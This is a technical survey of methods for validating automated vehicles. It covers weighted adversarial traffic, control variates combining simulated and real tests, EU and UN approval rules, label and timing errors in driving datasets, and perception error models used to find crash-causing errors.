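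The network controls only the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The other vehicles keep driving naturally. If the threatening vehicle would naturally cut in with a probability of 0.001 and the network raises this to 0.2, a cut-in multiplies the test's weight by 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. If the vehicle does not cut in, the weight is multiplied by 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. The final weight is the product of these factors over all moments of the test.

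Ordinary training fails at this task because almost every time step is harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from harmless steps. Feng and colleagues therefore removed those steps from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

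To check the method, the researchers simulated 234 million short highway drives in natural traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic. The crash rate was 0.000016% in natural traffic and 0.32% in trained traffic, about 20,000 times as high. After weighting, the trained traffic gave the same crash rate as natural traffic, within the margin of error, and similar distributions of crash types and impact speeds. The margin is fairly wide because the natural drives included only about 37 crashes.

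They then tested a real Lincoln running Autoware on a 4 km highway track and at Mcity, the university's urban test track, surrounded by virtual vehicles that reacted to its movements. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
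| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | **156** | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | **117** | 180,000 |

The speed-up is larger for the real car mainly because far more of its tests ended in a virtual crash. To reach the stated precision with so few tests, at least a sixth of the highway tests and a fifth of the urban tests must have ended in a crash, which is about 25 crashes on each track.

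The results for the real car have no independent check. Nobody drove it through 25 million tests in natural traffic, and that figure was calculated from the estimated crash rate. The experiment also varied only the roads and the behaviour of other vehicles, so the estimated rates leave out crashes with other causes, such as heavy rain.

### Narrow error bars around a wrong rate

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because they agree on average with the model of natural traffic, so an error in that model makes the estimated crash rate wrong too.

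Suppose that in the earlier example real drivers brake hard in one test in 2,000, but the model's rate is one in 10,000. The model might have been trained on recordings that smooth out sudden braking, as the Waymo data may. The true crash rate is then 0.0001. The engineers still count each crash as 0.0002 instead of 0.001, so their estimate is 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate.

| Number of tests | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | True rate |
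|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.000016 to 0.000024 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0000196 to 0.0000204 | 0.0001 |

If the simulation model is inaccurate, running more tests only narrows the interval around the wrong crash rate. The errors can multiply in longer tests. For example, if a crash requires three unusual manoeuvres in a row, and the model makes each of them half as likely as it really is, the estimated rate of such crashes is an eighth of the true rate.

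The interval can also be too narrow even when the traffic model is correct. If the trained traffic almost never produces a certain kind of crash, a short series of tests will probably contain none, and neither the estimate nor its interval will reflect that kind of crash. Feng and colleagues saw a related failure in one version of their training, in which the network caused more crashes as training went on but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

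A useful precaution is to repeat the estimate with a different model of natural traffic. This requires no extra driving, because engineers can reuse the same tests and only need to recalculate the weights with the new P. In the example, they would get 0.00002 with one model and 0.0001 with the other, and this fivefold difference would be a much better guide to the uncertainty than either interval.

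Later work has tried to make the traffic model more realistic. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) describes NeuralNDE, a learned traffic simulator that aims to reproduce the real distribution of speeds, gaps and yielding behaviour. The paper also compares collisions from DeepScenario, a public collection of simulated failures, with collisions that companies testing automated cars had reported in California. The two sets differed significantly in attributes such as weather, lighting and type of collision. DeepScenario's collisions come from a search for failures and are unweighted, so this difference does not mean that its traffic model is wrong. However, the share of rainy or night-time crashes in such a collection is not an estimate of their share on the road.

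### Control variates

A simulator can also help when its results are wrong, as long as its errors are consistent. Suppose engineers drive 100 scenarios with a real car, and the smallest distance to another vehicle averages 6.0 m. In simulation, the same 100 scenarios average 7.0 m, so the simulator is too optimistic. Another 10,000 simulated scenarios of the same kind average 7.5 m. The 100 scenarios were therefore somewhat harder than usual, and the real average of 6.0 m is probably too low for scenarios of this kind.

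The method of control variates uses this difference to correct the real average. If F is the real measurement, G the simulated measurement for the same scenario and G′ the measurement in the additional simulations, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i-\beta\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j\right).$$

The factor β reflects how much the real measurement changes, on average, when the simulated one changes by one unit. With β = 0.8, the corrected distance is 6.0 − 0.8 × (7.0 − 7.5) = 6.4 m. If the simulator overestimated every distance by another metre, both simulated averages would rise by one metre and the result would still be 6.4 m.

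The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

As the number of simulations grows, the factor in brackets approaches 1 − ρ² but can't fall below it. At a correlation of 0.8 this limit is 0.36, so 100 real runs combined with simulation give an estimate as precise as 278 real runs alone. At a correlation of 0.3 the limit is 0.91, and the same 100 runs are only as precise as 110.

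Unsafe events in simulation may well be only weakly correlated with unsafe events in the real world. If the transfer rates from the track test with the hesitating pedestrian applied to all the simulated crossings, the correlation between an unsafe result in simulation and one on the track would be about 0.29.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to real driving data at NVIDIA. It used a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes, and paired real drives with simulations of the same scenes under the same driving policy. For intersections, 138 pairs and 781 additional simulations reduced the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have required 807 real drives. For curves, 75 pairs and 423 additional simulations reduced the variance by 69.5%.

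These savings are large, but the correlation at the intersections was exceptionally high, at 0.995. The simulator started from recordings of the same drives, and the distance to the nearest vehicle in ordinary traffic depends largely on the scene, so this correlation does not show that the simulator can predict a collision.

When the correlation is low, Luo and colleagues use some of the pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scene. They tested this on nuPlan by using open-loop results, which take less compute, to estimate closed-loop ones. For intersections, control variates alone reduced the variance by up to 22%, and adding the network increased this to 35%.

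Pairs used for training cannot also be used for the estimate, which can cancel most of the gain. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and a network trained on 50 of the 200 pairs raised it to 0.62. According to the paper, matching the final precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this figure leaves out the pairs used for training. The variance fell by only 6%, which corresponds to about 6% more tests.

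Control variates also cannot produce a crash rate from a few crash-free miles. If none of the real runs ends in a crash, F is always zero, the best estimate of β is zero, and the simulations do not affect the result. Engineers have to measure something that crash-free runs also provide, such as the smallest distance, and then show separately how it relates to crashes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, dangerous cases.

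The additional simulations must also come from the same mix of scenarios as the real runs. If the 10,000 simulations in the example were deliberately dangerous and averaged 5.0 m, the corrected distance would be 4.4 m instead of 6.4 m. To use results from an adversarial search, engineers would first have to weight them by how often the scenarios occur in real traffic, as in importance sampling, which again requires a good traffic model.

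### Approval rules for simulation evidence

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. It allows simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulation is credible. The manufacturer has to document, among other things:

- the version of the software behind each result
- the training of the people who validate and use the simulation
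- the assumptions and known limits of the models
- the quality of the data used to validate them
- the parameters with the greatest influence on the results
- the agreement with real measurements, and the remaining uncertainty

The requirement on data quality could reveal many of the faults in real driving data, since the regulation mentions sensor bias, noise and sampling rate. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty from the choice of model, for example by comparing different models where possible. Recalculating a crash rate with a second traffic model would be one way to do this.

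The regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulated and real results. The manufacturer proposes a threshold and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. The authority reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests. A manufacturer could therefore report a very high correlation for ordinary driving, as in *Sim2Val*, leaving the authority to ask about emergencies.

Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation requires the authority to conduct or witness. These include tests with a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and with vehicles cutting in. The European Commission's 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adds rules for automated valet parking but leaves the simulation requirements unchanged.

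The United Nations now has two sets of rules on automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that Global Technical Regulation No. 26 was adopted on 24 June 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, present a documented safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

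UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicle approval, takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July 2026.

China issued its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027, according to *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (Xiao, 2026), an interview for the business news service Yicai. The standard builds on the global regulation, and Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) mentions more detailed requirements for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. Wang (2026) adds in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that it introduces standardized test scenarios.

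### Sifakis's objection

In Xiao's interview, Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, rejects the claim by some American companies that 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident show that their cars are safe. In his view, simulated miles mean nothing unless companies relate them to real driving and state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

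His more fundamental objection is that nobody has a theory of coverage for automated driving, meaning a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. Engineers have coverage criteria for conventional software. Without similar criteria for automated driving, he argues, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

Sifakis is also chief scientific adviser to an AI centre at Cao Cao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. The company is working on a method he favours, which divides driving into parts and verifies each one, starting with how a robotaxi picks up and drops off passengers. He estimates that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres and says verifying their combinations is the harder part. Fifteen manoeuvres can form 225 sequences of two and 3,375 sequences of three, not counting variations in traffic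 and weather.

The mileage claim is doubtful for another reason. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, 10 billion miles would include about 19,000 crashes, many of them caused by other drivers. If nobody hit the tested car, the simulated drivers were probably far safer than real ones, unless the companies counted only crashes that were their own car's fault.

The best reply to the objection about coverage is that a crash rate can be estimated statistically without a list of every dangerous situation, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without asking every voter. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, driving 275 million miles without a death puts an upper limit on the total risk from all causes, including those nobody has thought of. Importance sampling gives the same kind of estimate from far fewer tests. Even in conventional software, running every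 line of a program does not prove it is free of errors.

This reply works for real miles, but only partly for simulated ones. Importance sampling itself requires coverage, because every natural sequence of events that could lead to a crash must have some chance of occurring in the test. If the simulator contains no fallen ladders, weighting cannot account for the crashes they cause.

Real driving can at least put an upper limit on how often such gaps occur. If engineers examine 10 million real miles and find nothing that their simulator could not have produced, they can be 95% confident that such situations occur less than once in 3.3 million miles. This limit is still about 27 times the human death rate per mile, so the engineers would also have to show, without having seen any of these situations, that fewer than about one in 27 would kill someone.

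## Telling a data artefact from a weakness of the policy

A fault in the data can change a test score as much as a fault in the driving policy can, and researchers can't tell from the score alone which is responsible. To find out, they have to change one and hold the other fixed. The table compares how far eight experiments managed this.

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed | What else could explain the result |
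|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in Ingolstadt | Policy, attack, intersection | State layout, budget, open loop | Different stretches of driving |
| Shifted boxes in Argoverse 2 | Boxes used for scoring | Detector and lidar data | Nothing |
| Waymo tracks and Phoenix video | Dataset | Type of manoeuvre | Year, city, driving software, sensors, smoothing |
| Delayed sensor streams (DejaVu) | Age of camera and lidar data | Networks, recordings, labels | Old output scored against current positions |
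| Planners in rebuilt nuScenes scenes | Open or closed loop | Planner and street | Emergencies added only in closed loop |
| Pedestrian crossings on a track | Simulated or real car | Driving software, planned timings | Staging errors, chance |
| Stop-sign attacks on production cars | Attack, car model | Speed, route | Unknown differences between the cars' software |
| Crash rates with more dangerous traffic | Frequency of dangerous manoeuvres | Driving software, model of natural traffic | Chance, with only about 37 crashes in natural traffic |

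The box experiment has the cleanest design because Justo Miro and colleagues shifted the boxes but left the detector and its inputs unchanged. The fall in the detector's score therefore came entirely from the shifted boxes. They add that detectors might lose a similar amount in real driving because their training boxes contain the same errors, but they did not retrain the detector, so the experiment can't show this.

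In the Ingolstadt results, all three policies were about equally accurate without an attack. Mohan and colleagues similarly take this as proof that scarce training data did not cause the differences under attack. But networks that give the same output for every recorded state can still give different outputs for states outside the recordings, and scarce data makes this more likely. Retraining the policies on half the recordings and repeating the attacks would test whether scarce data contributed to the differences.

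### Four parts of a measured error

Let p be the true position and b the error of the label, so that the label is at p + b. The policy f should receive the input x, but the recording contains x + n, and an attack adds δ. The measured error then splits exactly into four parts:

$$f(x+n+\delta)-(p+b)=\underbrace{f(x)-p}_{\text{policy}}+\underbrace{f(x+n)-f(x)}_{\text{input error}}+\underbrace{f(x+n+\delta)-f(x+n)}_{\text{attack}}-\underbrace{b}_{\text{label}} .$$

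The parts of the error can point in opposite directions and cancel. ADE and FDE measure only the size of the total, so they can be low even when two of the parts are large. Anyone with the policy and the log can calculate the attack's part exactly, but separating the other three requires more accurate inputs or labels than the log contains. A fault in the training data counts as part of the policy's own error because the policy has learned it.

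A label error can change the measured distance by at most the size of that error. The worst-case label error for moving boxes in Ingolstadt is 0.7 m. Even if the reference paths there were wrong by that much, every average final error under PGD would still exceed 4.5 m, so label errors cannot explain these results. They could easily explain errors of a few centimetres, like those measured without an attack.

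### A policy that has learned a biased label

Suppose the true position is 0 and the label is at +0.30 m. Policy A predicts −0.05 m. Policy B, trained on labels with the same bias, predicts +0.25 m. An attack then shifts B's prediction by −0.30 m.

| Policy | Prediction | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 m | 0.35 m | 0.05 m |
| B | +0.25 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m |
| B under attack | −0.05 m | 0.35 m | 0.05 m |

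Without an attack, B scores better than A, although A's prediction is closer to the truth. The attack raises B's measured error from 0.05 to 0.35 m but lowers its true error from 0.25 to 0.05 m. Under attack, B makes exactly the same prediction that A makes without an attack.

FGSM and PGD would shift B's prediction in this harmless direction, because they move it away from the label and it starts just below the label. An upward shift of 0.30 m would put the prediction at +0.55 m, where the true error is 0.55 m but the measured error is only 0.25 m. The biased label therefore makes the harmless shift look serious and leads the attack away from the dangerous one.

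B is still sensitive to the attack, since its prediction moved by 0.30 m. This distance does not depend on the label, so it is worth reporting alongside the error.

### When label errors change a ranking

Label errors don't affect a direct comparison of a policy's predictions with and without an attack, but they can change which of two policies appears more accurate. In one dimension, a biased label reverses the ranking of two policies if the midpoint between their predictions lies between the true value and the label. For A and B, the midpoint is 0.10 m, which lies between the true value of 0 and the label of 0.30 m. If they had predicted 5 and 6 m, the midpoint would be 5.5 m, and a label error of 0.30 m could not change their order. Biased labels are therefore most likely to reverse rankings among policies that are already accurate.

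Random label errors do less harm. If e is a policy's true error and the label errors average zero and are unrelated to it, then

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(e-b)^2\big]=\mathrm{E}[e^2]+\mathrm{E}[b^2].$$

Random label errors add the same amount to every policy's mean squared error, so the ranking stays the same if there are enough samples. This is only approximately true for average displacement error (ADE), which averages distances without squaring them. A constant label bias b also adds −2b·E[e] to the mean squared error, where e is the policy's error, and this favours policies whose errors point in the same direction as the bias. It can affect comparisons between policies trained on different datasets, because bounding boxes tend to sit ahead of moving objects in Argoverse 2 and behind them in TruckScenes.

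Correcting real label errors has changed model rankings in some studies but not in others. When people re-annotated KITTI, a general-purpose detector moved from fourth place to first. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, based on human checks of labels flagged by a program. Correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change the overall rankings. The paper also describes a way to find how common such errors must be to change a ranking.

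Suppose model C classifies 82% of the correctly labelled images correctly and 40% of the images whose labels needed correction. Model D manages 80% and 60%. If q is the share of images whose labels needed correction, their accuracies are

$$82-42q\quad\text{and}\quad 80-20q$$

per cent, which are equal at q = 2/22, or about 9%. C is ahead if 3.3% of the images are of this kind, and D is ahead if 10% are. The stable rankings on the ten test sets are only limited reassurance for driving data, because a lidar timing error can displace the box of every fast vehicle, not just a few per cent of them.

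### Seven control experiments

Each of these controls tests one alternative explanation for a poor robustness score.

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | Would ordinary sensor noise do the same damage? |
| A budget scaled to each quantity | Does the damage come from an implausibly large change to one quantity? |
| Padding and flags left alone | Does the attack work through numbers that describe no road user? |
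| A corrected subset of labels | Does the score or ranking depend on faulty labels? |
| Deliberate time shifts | Has the policy learned a timing error from its training log? |
| Repeated runs | Is the difference larger than the variation between identical tests? |
| The same perturbation in closed loop | Does a wrong plan cause a crash, or does the car recover? |

In the linear example with 97 inputs, the attack moved the path about ten times as far as random noise did. A similar gap in a real policy would mean the damage depends on carefully chosen changes. If random noise did nearly as much damage, the policy would be unsafe even without an attacker.

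**Scaled budgets.** The budget for each quantity can be set from its measured error. For the helicopter recordings in Phoenix, Zhang and colleagues calculated a standard deviation of 1.52 m for the gap between two vehicles and 0.09 m/s for their relative speed. The Ingolstadt budget of 0.05 is a thirtieth of the first value but more than half of the second. A car's own sensors would have different errors, so each test vehicle needs its own measurements. The 1.52 m figure also holds only if the two vehicles' position errors are independent. If an error in aligning the video shifts both vehicles together, the true error in the gap is smaller.

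Researchers would run the attack once on the full state and once with the padding and flags fixed. They have to calculate the second attack from scratch, because if they only reset the padding after a full attack, the remaining changes would no longer be the most harmful ones, and the policy would look more robust than it is.

Correcting the labels in a few sequences is enough to check whether a ranking of detectors depends on faulty labels. Justo Miro and colleagues have already corrected the ten fastest sequences in Argoverse 2, and researchers could score several detectors against both the original and the corrected labels. Ten sequences are probably too few to retrain a detector, so this would measure how faulty labels affect the scores but not how they affect what the detectors learned.

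Comparisons between real and simulated images also need the same labelling rules for both. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues ran the same two detectors on five KITTI scenes and on simulated copies of them. The simulator labels every vehicle in view, however small, so the researchers removed all boxes under 15 pixels wide or high to match the smallest boxes in the real data. Otherwise, a detector could have scored lower in simulation for missing distant cars that nobody had labelled in the real images.

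For a second comparison, they simulated an intersection in Eindhoven and placed vehicles at random along its lanes, so a difference in scores could come from the traffic as well as the images. They conclude that simulation can approximate real performance, but that it is still hard to show that a particular simulation represents reality.

Researchers can check for timing errors by shifting the lidar data in steps, from 100 ms too old to 100 ms too new. If a policy does best with a shift of 50 ms, its training log or the test log probably has a constant timing error. Repeating the test on a recording with verified clocks would show which log has the error. Shifts that make the data too new require a recording, because a live car cannot use measurements it has not yet taken.

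DejaVu, by Shahriar and colleagues, compared detections from old data with current labels. As a related control, detections made when both sensors are one frame late could be scored against the labels from one frame earlier. If the score recovers, the network detected the objects correctly and the loss came only from the age of the data.

Repeating an open-loop test on the same log adds no information, because a fixed network returns the same path for the same input. Testers need to repeat the training with different random starting weights, or repeat the drive itself.

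An open-loop attack can move the end of a two-second plan by eight metres, but the car may follow that plan for only a tenth of a second before the policy makes a new one. In closed-loop tests, researchers can repeat the same change to the input at every step, which imitates a constant sensor fault, or recalculate it for each new state, which imitates an attacker. A policy might recover from one but not the other.

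### Perception error models

A planner tested on a simulator's exact object positions never has to cope with perception errors. A perception error model adds them without simulating camera images or laser pulses. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, describe it as a function that takes the true objects W and returns what the car would perceive:

$$\mathrm{PEM}(W)\approx W+E .$$

The error E covers missed objects and wrong positions. To measure it, the researchers ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings, matched its detections to annotated boxes within 10 m of them, and calculated the differences. Their model divides the car's surroundings into cells 10 m deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility for each. Each combination of cell and visibility level has seven numbers, five for position errors and two for how detections begin and end.

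Those last two numbers show how long gaps in detection last, which a detection rate does not. Let a be the probability that the software finds a missed object again in the next frame, and c the probability that it loses a detected one. It then detects the object in a/(a + c) of all frames, and a gap lasts 1/a frames on average. The detection rate is 80% both when a = 0.8 and c = 0.2 and when a = 0.2 and c = 0.05, but the average gap is 1.25 frames in the first case and five in the second. nuScenes has two annotated frames a second, so five frames last 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 m.

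Piazzoni and colleagues modelled the perception errors of a camera, a lidar and the two combined, and used these models to test Apollo's planner in the SVL simulator. In the three scenarios, a pedestrian stepped into the road, a slower vehicle drove ahead, or both. They ran each combination of model and scenario 500 times, and each scenario 250 times without perception errors.

The detection rate alone would not have predicted how safely the car drove in these tests. With the camera model, the car detected the pedestrian about as often as with the other models, but it could not handle her safely because it misplaced her so badly that the planner did not foresee the collision. Behind the slower vehicle, the camera model gave safe results in 38.4% of runs. All three models did better when the pedestrian and the vehicle appeared together, because the car drove more slowly.

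The model also has gaps. It never adds an object that isn't there, so it cannot cause false braking. It draws each position error independently, whereas a real error may persist for several frames and be harder for a tracker to filter out. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that validating a model fitted to real data would require physical tests, which they did not carry out.

An annotation error can enter such a model unnoticed, because the model treats the annotated box as the truth. If a detector is perfect but the annotated boxes are 0.3 m too far forward, the model will place every simulated object 0.3 m too far back. If the detector has instead learned the same bias from its training boxes, its measured error will be zero, and the simulated car will have perfect perception even though the real one does not. Fitting the model to the original boxes and then to a corrected subset would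 reveal both problems.

### Searching for the errors that cause a crash

Random draws from an error model can miss rare, dangerous combinations. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) fitted an error model to the detector BEVFusion on nuScenes, then adjusted their driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random draws for each of five traffic scenarios in CARLA. That is a fairly weak guarantee, since a system that fails in 3% of draws still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

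The researchers next searched for errors that cause a collision while the detector's score stays as high as possible:

1. They hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole drive and check whether this causes a collision.
2. If it does, they shorten the period to the minimum that still causes one.
3. They restore detections at random, add small errors in position and direction, and keep a change if the score rises and the car still crashes.

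The search succeeded in all five scenarios. In a left turn, one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 cm were enough to cause a collision. Most of the errors the search found scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on nuScenes, so a good detection score does not guarantee safe driving.

A fault in the labels cannot explain these crashes, because the simulator supplies every vehicle's true position. One planner calculates its path by optimization and the other uses a standard car-following rule, so neither had learned a bias from recorded drives. The crashes come from how the planner and the object tracker respond to wrong inputs. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, but Sadeghi and colleagues saw very little difference when they ran the full simulation instead.

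It is much less certain how often such errors would occur on the road. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the harmful errors, the share of drives that still ended in failure fell quickly, while the detection scores stayed high for longer. The dangerous combinations are therefore fairly isolated. They were quite likely under the error model, but a high likelihood for one exact sequence is weak evidence about frequency, which also depends on how many similar sequences cause a crash. They could not calculate the overall frequency, so they could not show whether it was above an acceptable limit.

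### From a discrepancy to a test verdict

Sadeghi and colleagues traced specific perception errors to a collision. It is unclear how often research on the reality gap does something comparable. An October 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues started with 4,195 publications and selected 235 that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce it and 56 only measure it.

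The researchers grouped the measurements into four families. The numbers overlap because a study can use several.

| Family of metrics | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | 107 | Detection accuracy on real and simulated images |
| Driving behaviour | 96 | Difference between real and simulated paths |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 | Acceleration or steering |
| Safety outcomes | 34 | Collision rate |

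Only 61 studies used at least two families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. These counts imply that 140 used exactly one. Only about one study in seven measured a safety outcome.

Even the 61 studies do not necessarily link a discrepancy to a test verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a difference between simulation and reality changes how the car drives, which in turn changes whether it passes the test. A paper can report that its simulated images look wrong and that its simulated car crashes more often without showing that the images caused the crashes. To show that, researchers have to correct the images, keep everything else the same and check whether the crashes stop. The mapping study recorded each paper's metrics but not whether the paper tested these causal links, so it cannot determine how many did.

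The size of a discrepancy also does not reliably predict whether it will change the test result. At 50 km/h, a braking delay of 50 ms adds 0.7 m to the stopping distance. A car that would have stopped 0.5 m before a pedestrian now hits her, but one that would have stopped 5 m away still passes the test. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the results of paired simulated and real-world tests separately for routine scenarios and for those near the boundary between passing and failing.

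The mapping study covers only peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018, and after an initial phase most publications were assessed by only one reviewer. Other researchers would find it hard to add the missing controls, because 188 of the 235 studies (80%) reported no public code, data or other test material.
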